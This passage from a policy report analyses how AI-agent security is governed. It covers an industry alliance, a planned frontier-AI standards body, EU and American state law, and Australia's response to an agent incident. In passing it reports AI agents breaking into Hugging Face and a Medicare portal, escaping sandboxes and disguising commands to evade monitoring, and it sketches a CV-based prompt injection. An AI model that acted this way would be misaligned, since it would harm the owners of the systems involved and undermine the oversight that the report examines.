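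Security specialists had doubts from the beginning. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, quotes Exabeam's security chief, Kevin Kirkwood, who wanted the leading model developers to take part and the industry to agree on liability when an agent exceeds its task. If the login in the Larkfield case had succeeded, it would have been unclear whether Larkfield, the cloud provider or the model's developer should pay for the damage. SAFE deliberately avoids assigning blame, which may encourage reporting but leaves liability to contracts and courts.

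The absence of these developers also weakens SAFE directly. OpenAI and Anthropic built the agents in the summer's best-known incidents, but as non-members, neither would have had to report those incidents to SAFE. Three large laboratories are instead planning their own standards body.

Gene Moody of Action1 objected more generally that anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can remove its safety controls, because those controls are just another layer of software. Open tools can protect an operator who wants protection, but an attacker will leave them out. The alliance could reply that this is true of any defensive tool, and that such tools are still worth having. That reply works for the harness tools, but it is a weaker argument for releasing more capable weights.

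The alliance's rules were also unclear. NVIDIA's announcement contains no charter, voting procedure or method for resolving disputes, and in August TinyFish found no governance structure for SAFE. The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation also hosts, has at least disclosed what its largest members pay and which decisions they influence. Moving the alliance to the Linux Foundation, a neutral host, reduces NVIDIA's formal control but doesn't by itself settle who decides what SAFE may publish about a member.

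John Strand of Black Hills Information Security thought many such initiatives were trying to set industry standards before governments could legislate. NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, came close to confirming this in October at a conference in Prague. He described talks in Washington about new rules for open and closed models, and told Tech.eu that NVIDIA was trying to "get in front of this conversation".

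When asked whether the alliance was only symbolic, Weatherford said its success would depend on its members' collaboration and pointed to how many had joined. He accepted that a company might ask whether sharing information was in its interest. A long membership list is weak evidence that members will share information, since a company risks much less by joining than by disclosing an embarrassing failure. Asked about OpenAI's absence, he said several big companies had not signed and the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of applicants. He did not say whether OpenAI had applied.

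## The Standards Authority for Frontier AI: a self-regulator planned by three laboratories

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out of the Open Secure AI Alliance, but they are planning their own standards body for frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set rules for testing models and reporting incidents, whereas the alliance mainly shares tools.

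### From a federal body to a private one

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for an American standards body that the federal government would oversee and AI companies would mostly fund. Developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that Hassabis wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would be running by the end of the year.

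The laboratories had a commercial reason to want a predictable procedure. In June, the government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules.

The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the proposal within a day, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the legal power to block unsafe models.

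The government's part in the plan then ended. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* cites reports that the treasury secretary was considering a similar regulator and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised President Trump against the idea. Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* explains that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

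The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported in September that the three companies were already in talks. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on an idea that began with Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

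At least one news aggregator has since said the authority has formally launched, probably because it misread the September reports, which describe a plan and rely on unnamed people familiar with it. No more reliable source appears to have confirmed a launch, so as of December 2026 the authority is best treated as a plan.

### The comparison with FINRA

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private organisation, but much of its power comes from federal law. A firm that trades securities for the public generally has to be a member. FINRA writes rules for its members, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of these rules, usually after asking for public comment.

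FINRA's examiners can inspect a firm's records. If they find misconduct, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm, and can bar individuals from the industry. Those it punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

FINRA can expel a brokerage that refuses to show examiners its customer records, and the brokerage then can't lawfully carry on the same business without FINRA membership. If a laboratory refused to show the planned authority a failed safety test, it could leave the authority and release the model anyway, unless a law or contract prevented this.

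| | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | The authority as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that trade for the public | Voluntary at first | Three founders and no known duty to join |
| Rule-making | FINRA drafts rules and the SEC approves most of them | The body sets benchmarks and develops tests, and works with federal agencies on national security | The authority sets standards, with no known public approval |
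| Examination | FINRA's staff inspect firms | The body reviews models before release | Standards for testing before release, and certified outside auditors |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion and bans on individuals | Eventually, a model that fails can't be deployed in the US | Not set out |
| Federal supervision | The SEC | Yes, but Hassabis names no agency | None |

The authority would therefore write rules as FINRA does, and perhaps carry out some examinations, but it would lack the legal backing that makes brokerages comply. Federal supervision also protects smaller firms, because the SEC can reject a FINRA rule that unfairly favours large ones. A small AI developer with the same complaint about the authority would have to persuade the companies that wrote the rule, or sue.

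### Tests, audits and incident reports

The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to the reports Stan summarises. An auditor that a laboratory chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Certification could help because the certifier can withdraw its approval from auditors who do poor work, though this certifier would presumably depend on the same laboratories for its money.

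The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the developers' own safety frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. The planned authority could supply thresholds and auditors, but without sanctions, each company's management would still decide what to do about a bad result.

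The body Hassabis proposes would test a model's abilities in hacking, biology and other dangerous fields, and look for signs that an agent deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. It would revise the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write them at first, but the body would later write its own and keep them private so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

It is unclear whether the laboratories would also test each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. A rival has the skill to find faults and little reason to hide them, but testing also gives it a close look at a competitor's product.

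The incident reports would overlap with those in SAFE, the alliance's proposed reporting scheme, but would also cover OpenAI and Anthropic. Unless the two groups agree to share their reports, they could end up with two collections that nobody compares.

### Agent harnesses

Hassabis proposes tests of models and doesn't mention harnesses. But an agent can't run without a harness, so the body would have to choose one. OpenAI's preliminary test of its production harness and system prompt suggested that this choice may matter a great deal. Whether a model passes could therefore depend on software that the standard doesn't specify.

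A test before a model's release would also miss faults that a company introduces later. Meged's attacks on coding agents, for example, exploited trust decisions in the harness, which a developer can update without releasing a new model. Incident reports could cover such faults if the authority defines an incident broadly enough. Nothing in the September reports suggests that the authority would set standards for sandboxes, credentials or egress control.

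### Open-weight developers

Hassabis wants the rules to apply to every frontier model, open or closed, from any country. He also wants open-source representatives on the board. Models below the frontier would be exempt, which would spare most start-ups and universities.

The exemption could also cover dangerous models. Under the proposal, a model counts as frontier if it reaches certain scores on a set of benchmarks, which the body would update as AI improves. If the required scores rise with the best closed models, an open-weight model several months behind might fall below them even though it can do everything that made last year's models worth testing. A fixed threshold for each dangerous ability would avoid this, but would bring more small developers under the rules as their models improved.

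Laboratories would also work with the body on critical vulnerabilities found after a release. Testing before release is more important for open-weight models because nobody can recall released weights, but a voluntary body has the least influence over those models.

TechCentral identifies China as the clearest gap, because Hassabis doesn't explain how an American body would make developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai submit their models. Z.ai's founder argues that security comes from broad access. Requiring models to be tested before they enter the American market could at least deter American companies from building products on an untested model, though it couldn't stop individuals from downloading the weights. The September plan has no such requirement.

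### Expertise and speed

One argument for self-regulation is that the companies building frontier models understand the technology best. Testing these models takes scarce specialists and a lot of computing power, and Hassabis thinks industry money is needed for both. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building the models, according to Scripps News, though he wanted the government to help write the standards. He also said the companies had not agreed on what the standards should be.

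A private body can also start without a new law and revise a test as soon as models outgrow it. NIST, by comparison, has been slow to publish advice on agents. But the authority has not yet shown that it can move quickly. In July Hassabis spoke of a timeline of months, and five months later the laboratories had apparently not opened it.

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. Political independence is an advantage if officials might otherwise approve or block models to reward friends. But it doesn't make the body independent of the companies. That would require a board they can't appoint or dismiss and funding they can't withdraw.

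### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few rivals setting them. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he thinks the public and governments should provide the solutions, in consultation with industry.

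Cohere competes with all three laboratories, so it would benefit if they had less influence over the rules. The exemption for less capable models answers part of its complaint, since it might cover Cohere. But whoever sets the benchmarks decides whose models need testing. aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company which helps set a safety threshold can affect when, and whether, a competitor's model clears it. For example, a required test might cost a few million dollars, which Google could easily pay but a smaller developer might not be able to.

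Publishing the tests' results and costs, and letting smaller developers vote on the thresholds, would make this kind of abuse harder. The September reports don't describe either safeguard.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. In September, Amodei proposed that the leading laboratories slow down together and asked for a narrow waiver so they could discuss it. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. In his view, they are asking for protection from new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

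Whether the plan complies with antitrust law depends largely on what the laboratories agree to do. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement in which the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. That statement probably covers the three laboratories telling each other how an agent escaped from a sandbox. The legality of a common safety test is less certain and would probably depend on whether the test shuts out competitors without a good safety reason.

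An agreement to delay new models is much riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat it as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing laws offer only partial protection. Hassabis's body could have coordinated a slowdown if necessary. The September reports list no such power for the authority, so Ferguson's criticism applies more directly to Amodei's proposal than to the authority.

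Dropping federal oversight may have increased the antitrust risk. Courts have protected some of the financial industry's self-regulatory rules from antitrust suits because the SEC supervises them, and a purely private authority couldn't use that argument.

Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has since offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. Two former senior antitrust officials, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, argue that AI companies don't need an antitrust exemption, Mondaq reports. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough.

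### The laboratories' replies

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said he saw no need for an antitrust waiver for the three companies to discuss safety. On that point, OpenAI is closer to the antitrust officials than to Amodei.

Lehane also denies that the authority is meant to replace public enforcement, writing that industry standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards (quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*). On 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists what OpenAI wants from Congress, including common testing protocols, rules on reporting incidents and prompt written notice when a model gets around security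 controls.

Anthropic can make the same reply, since Amodei wants an agency that could block his own company's models. These requests are good evidence that the two companies aren't simply trying to avoid regulation. But Ferguson's suspicion could still be right, because a large company can afford to comply with binding rules that its smaller competitors can't. Until Congress acts, the authority would operate without the public enforcement that Lehane says should accompany it.

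### The Frontier Model Forum, the Appia Foundation and the White House accord

The same three laboratories already belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, introduced it in 2023 as a joint project with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum describes itself as a non-profit that identifies good practice, supports research and helps companies and governments share information. It supports standards development but doesn't license models or punish members. The planned authority would go further by certifying auditors, although it might have no more power than the forum to make a company obey.

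The Appia Foundation's assessment specifications address the narrower problem of what an assessor should check. Shared specifications could make two auditors' results easier to compare, but they don't require a laboratory to hire an auditor or act on the findings.

The White House accord of 29 September has a broader membership than the planned authority. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, as did Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Both are voluntary, but the accord's signatories have given the government dates for specific steps. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said after a meeting on 3 December that each company would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. The companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have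 an independent board committee review their compliance.

Those controls are supposed to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". A company could hardly do that without limiting what its agents can reach, so the accord comes closer to covering the harness than anything in the reports about the authority. The accord's weakness is that each company hires its own auditor. The authority could help by certifying auditors, but the laboratories hoped to launch it at about the time of the accord's deadline for hiring them, so most signatories will probably choose an auditor before the authority has certified any.

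## Laws: how the European Union, American states and Australia turn norms into duties

A law can make recommended practices mandatory, but it has to specify who owes each duty. Duties are hard to assign for an agent because one company may train the model, volunteers may write the harness, and another company may sell the two together. The European Union gives most of these parties some duties, while American states and Australia focus on the developers of the most capable models.

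### The AI Act's security duties

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. An agent counts as a system, so the rules for systems cover its harness as well as its model.

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). It applies only to high-risk systems, which include safety components of products such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. A coding agent for ordinary programming is usually not covered.

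The cybersecurity requirement covers outsiders who exploit a weakness to change how the system behaves, which fits indirect prompt injection well. Robustness covers unintended errors and faults, such as an agent deleting a folder because it misread a request. Nolte and colleagues point out that an earlier EU law, the Cybersecurity Act, treats both kinds of threat as cybersecurity. A certificate under that law can count towards Article 15, so a company may be unsure how much of the article its certificate covers.

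Researchers mostly study how to make models robust, while Article 15 applies to whole systems. This broader scope is probably an advantage for agents, because a company can rely on limits in the harness as well as on the model. But the law doesn't specify how much protection is "appropriate".

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, those whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the developer must test the model against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. This last duty mainly guards against theft or tampering at the developer and doesn't directly regulate a customer's harness.

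Article 55 may also not cover models that developers use only internally. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before anyone places them on the market. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release, so Article 55 may not have applied to it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in that attack, was on sale.

### The security chapter of the code of practice

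Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet Article 55. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused.

Under its safety and security chapter, a developer first sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand, including outside criminals and its own staff. It then chooses protections that meet the goal, such as limits on who can reach the weights, and has the protections tested. The chapter also sets reporting deadlines, including five days for a developer that learns its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

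These protections apply until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights. The chapter also exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Both exceptions are sensible for preventing theft, but if open-weight models keep improving, more of developers' older closed models will become exempt from this part of the code.

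Following the code doesn't give a developer the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, confirms that such codes have "limited legal effect" and don't create this presumption.

### Where the open-source exemption stops

Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts a developer from both duties if it publishes the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content.

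The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that transparency and an open licence are not enough to excuse such a model. A developer that publishes the model's weights must therefore do the same testing, risk reduction and incident reporting as one that keeps them private, and must do much of this work before release.

Publishing weights doesn't guarantee the exemption for a smaller model either. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires separate permission above a certain number of users. Developers that release models under the new Chinese licences that set separate terms for large commercial users may therefore have to provide the full documentation.

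The Act also exempts many open-source AI systems, but not high-risk ones. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) warns that a developer may lose the exemption by making money from the system, including through paid technical support.

### Harmonised standards and the missing cybersecurity text

A harmonised standard turns a broad duty into requirements that an engineer can check. At the European Commission's request, Europe's standards organisations draft the standard, consult their national members and publish it. The Commission then checks the text against the law and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

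Once the Commission has listed the standard, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume it complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The standard remains voluntary, but a company that takes another route has to prove that its protections are adequate.

The cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, prEN 18282, was still a draft in 2026. National members could comment on it from 15 May to 14 July, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The outcome doesn't appear to be public. The Commission originally asked for the Act's standards by 30 April 2025.

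To speed up delayed AI standards, Europe's two main standards organisations decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on those that receive a positive response from members. CEN and CENELEC (2025) call this exceptional and temporary. Comments from the consultation have to wait for the next version, so a company could get a presumption of conformity from a standard with known faults.

The Act's quality management standard, which covers how a company organises its compliance work, took a little under a year to get from consultation to legal effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard begins to apply. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would be ready around mid-2027.

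Even then, prEN 18282 will cover only part of an agent's security. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the standard's subject as cybersecurity specific to AI systems, not conventional cybersecurity. A company that followed only this standard might miss conventional flaws like the two in ChatGPT Agent.

### The amended dates

The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems partly because the standards were delayed. The table also includes the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of hardware and software sold in the EU.

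| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for systems with listed high-risk purposes, such as recruitment; the previous date was 2 August 2026 |
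| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act's main security requirements |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices; the previous date was 2 August 2027 |

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply to it stays exempt until its design changes significantly. This exemption suits machines that rarely change, but a harness may be updated every week. It is unclear whether a new tool, a different model or a looser permission rule would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

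### A downloaded model in an open-source harness

Suppose a Dutch company called Tessel downloads an open-weight model, puts it into an open-source harness and sells the resulting agent to employers, who install it to sort job applications. An applicant could hide text in a CV that tells the agent to rank her first or email her the other candidates' details.

Recruitment is one of the AI Act's listed purposes, so Tessel becomes the provider of a high-risk system. From 2 December 2027, it has to meet Article 15, document the system, make it keep logs and design it so that a person can oversee it. These duties apply even though Tessel wrote neither the model nor the harness. Tessel can assess its own compliance because, among the listed purposes, the Act currently requires outside assessment only for some biometric systems.

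Tessel is also a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. It will have to check the components it uses, sell the product with secure default settings and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. A regulator might well object if Tessel sold a harness with the sandbox off by default, as it is in OpenClaw. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a vulnerability in their product is being actively exploited.

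| Party | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | A copyright policy and training summary; documentation unless exempt; Article 55 if the model has systemic risk | Unclear for the weights alone |
| The harness's volunteer maintainers | Usually nothing | Usually nothing, though a foundation that supports the project may have light duties |
| Tessel | The duties of a high-risk provider, including Article 15 | The duties of a manufacturer |
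| The employer | Follow the instructions, assign someone to oversee the agent and keep its logs | No manufacturer's duties |

Under the July amendments, a product that meets the relevant requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, so Tessel doesn't have to prove its cybersecurity twice. It still has to show that the agent is accurate and robust, for instance that it doesn't misread an unusual CV.

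The duties of Tessel's suppliers are less clear. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on what information and help the provider will get. The July text exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components, which should cover the harness, but it explicitly excludes general-purpose models from the exemption. Tessel may therefore need a written agreement with its model's developer, even though it may have downloaded the model from a public page without contacting them.

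It is unclear whether publishing weights makes the developer a supplier in this sense, or whether a standard licence would count as the agreement. These questions have mattered more since July, because the amendments added a fine for breaking this duty. A developer of a complete AI system can more easily avoid having to help a company that turns the system into a high-risk one, by clearly specifying that nobody may do so.

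The Cyber Resilience Act forbids selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities and defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a susceptibility to attack. Planted instructions succeeded against every model in the 13-model competition, so a strict reading could keep every agent off the market. Regulators will more likely ask whether an attack could do practical harm in the finished product. Tessel would then have a good argument if its agent could read only one CV at a time and couldn't send email.

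The Act also defines software as computer code, while a model's weights are numbers that a program loads, so it isn't certain that a developer who publishes only weights has supplied software. Tessel's product more clearly counts as software because it is a complete program. But if Tessel ran the agent on its own servers and sold access through a website, much of the service could fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, though the AI Act would still apply.

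Fine-tuning could give Tessel further duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Training on a few thousand old job applications would use far less. Removing a model's refusals could also use far less, so the threshold is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety.

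National authorities would normally supervise Tessel, but the Commission's AI Office would usually supervise the model's developer if it sold the same recruitment agent itself. Two similar agents could face different regulators, which makes a common cybersecurity standard more important. The July amendments also created a category for bodies qualified to assess "Agentic AI", but that category does not set how secure an agent must be.

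### California, New York and Illinois

Tessel would probably have no duties under the main American state laws on frontier AI, because it doesn't train frontier models. California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law applies the same thresholds to open and closed models, but a smaller open-weight developer could fall below the revenue threshold.

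Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes the three states' duties and start dates. The table also includes two Californian bills in the form legislators introduced in 2025. Neither is among the state requirements in the published summary of Tam's November 2026 article.

| Law or bill | Who it covers | Who checks | Against what |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Large frontier developers, with some duties for smaller ones | State officials receive incident reports and can take a developer to court | The law and the developer's own published framework |
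| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | State officials | The law and the developer's own published framework |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Frontier developers | An independent auditor, every year | Presumably the law and the developer's own framework |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | Developers that seek certification | A private body approved by the state's attorney general | That body's own rules |
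| California's AB 1405, as introduced | Companies that audit AI | A state agency that registers auditors | Rules for auditors, not a technical standard for agents |

SB 53 lets each company decide how to manage its risks but requires it to publish its plan and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with many contributors, defends this approach, arguing that regulators don't yet have enough evidence to write detailed rules. The published plans and incident reports should supply some of that evidence. Several contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Californian office that receives the incident reports, so the report draws on unusual expertise but is not fully independent.

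A developer with a vague framework can comply easily. SB 53 requires the developer to explain how its framework incorporates national and international standards, which could include NIST's or ETSI's, but the developer still chooses how to apply them. An annual audit in Illinois could catch a developer that ignores its own framework, but would do less about a weak framework unless the auditor can also judge the framework's quality.

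SB 813 would have let private bodies write rules and certify models. Under the 2025 version, a certified developer could have used the certificate as a defence if sued over injury or property damage. That is a stronger incentive than the laboratories' planned standards authority can offer, but it would also have made a careless certifier more dangerous, because victims could have lost their cases. AB 1405 addressed the conduct of certifiers and auditors by requiring AI auditors to register and giving the public a way to report misconduct.

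The security rules in SB 53, much like those in the European code, apply only until a model's weights are released. A developer's framework has to cover how the company protects unreleased weights. Before publishing a new frontier model, a large developer has to report its assessment of catastrophic risks, but SB 53 doesn't require a licence or let the state block the release.

Its incident rules count a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Neither has been reported from the Hugging Face break-in. Another part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents disguised some commands, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it applies. The alliance's draft SAFE rules would cover the break-in much more clearly.

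### Australia after the Medicare incident

Australia's government reached its position after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. The affected services included the statistics reporting portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

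A rapid review led by the prime minister's department made 18 recommendations. It recommended that the government consider requiring reports, with deadlines, of cyber incidents involving agents and of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. It also recommended considering criminal law reform for serious misconduct. The government accepted all 18, although several commit it only to consider or explore a change.

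On 10 November 2026, the day it released the recommendations, the government also announced plans for binding rules on frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. The companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- report incidents to the government rapidly;
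- publish their safety and security frameworks;
- adapt when the standards change.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The plan is more ambitious than SB 53 because outsiders would evaluate the models and the government could update the standards. But in November there was no draft law, start date or definition of a frontier AI company. Piper Alderman also lists the size of the penalties and the meaning of "rapidly" as open questions.

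It is unclear whether a foreign open-weight developer would count as operating in Australia if Australians download its weights but it has no office and sells no service there. The developer also couldn't maintain security controls on copies that other companies run. The government could extend the duties to those companies, but Piper Alderman notes that the announced duties are not aimed at most organisations that use AI.

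The review also considered how legal risk discourages companies from reporting near misses. SAFE can't remove that risk, but Australia already limits how authorities can use some information that companies disclose about cyber incidents. The review recommended exploring the same kind of protection for AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a parliamentary committee made a similar proposal. But the November announcement didn't promise this protection. Too much protection could also make it harder to punish reckless companies.

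### Federal policy on open weights

As of late November 2026, the US federal government appeared to have no general restriction on publishing, downloading or using open-weight models, though it had reportedly considered banning Chinese ones that summer. Some federal agencies have banned DeepSeek's products from their own devices, but those bans don't stop private companies from running the weights.

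Earlier federal policy also treated published weights leniently. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted openly published ones. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and its AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight development. In June 2026, the government used export law to freeze Anthropic's closed models. Applying the same law to weights already public would be harder, because American export rules generally exclude published software and information.

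Members of Congress from both parties have proposed stricter rules. According to Tam, the proposals include independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before deployment, and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law. An evaluation before release could apply to both open and closed models, but a duty to shut down a downloaded model would have to fall on whoever runs it.
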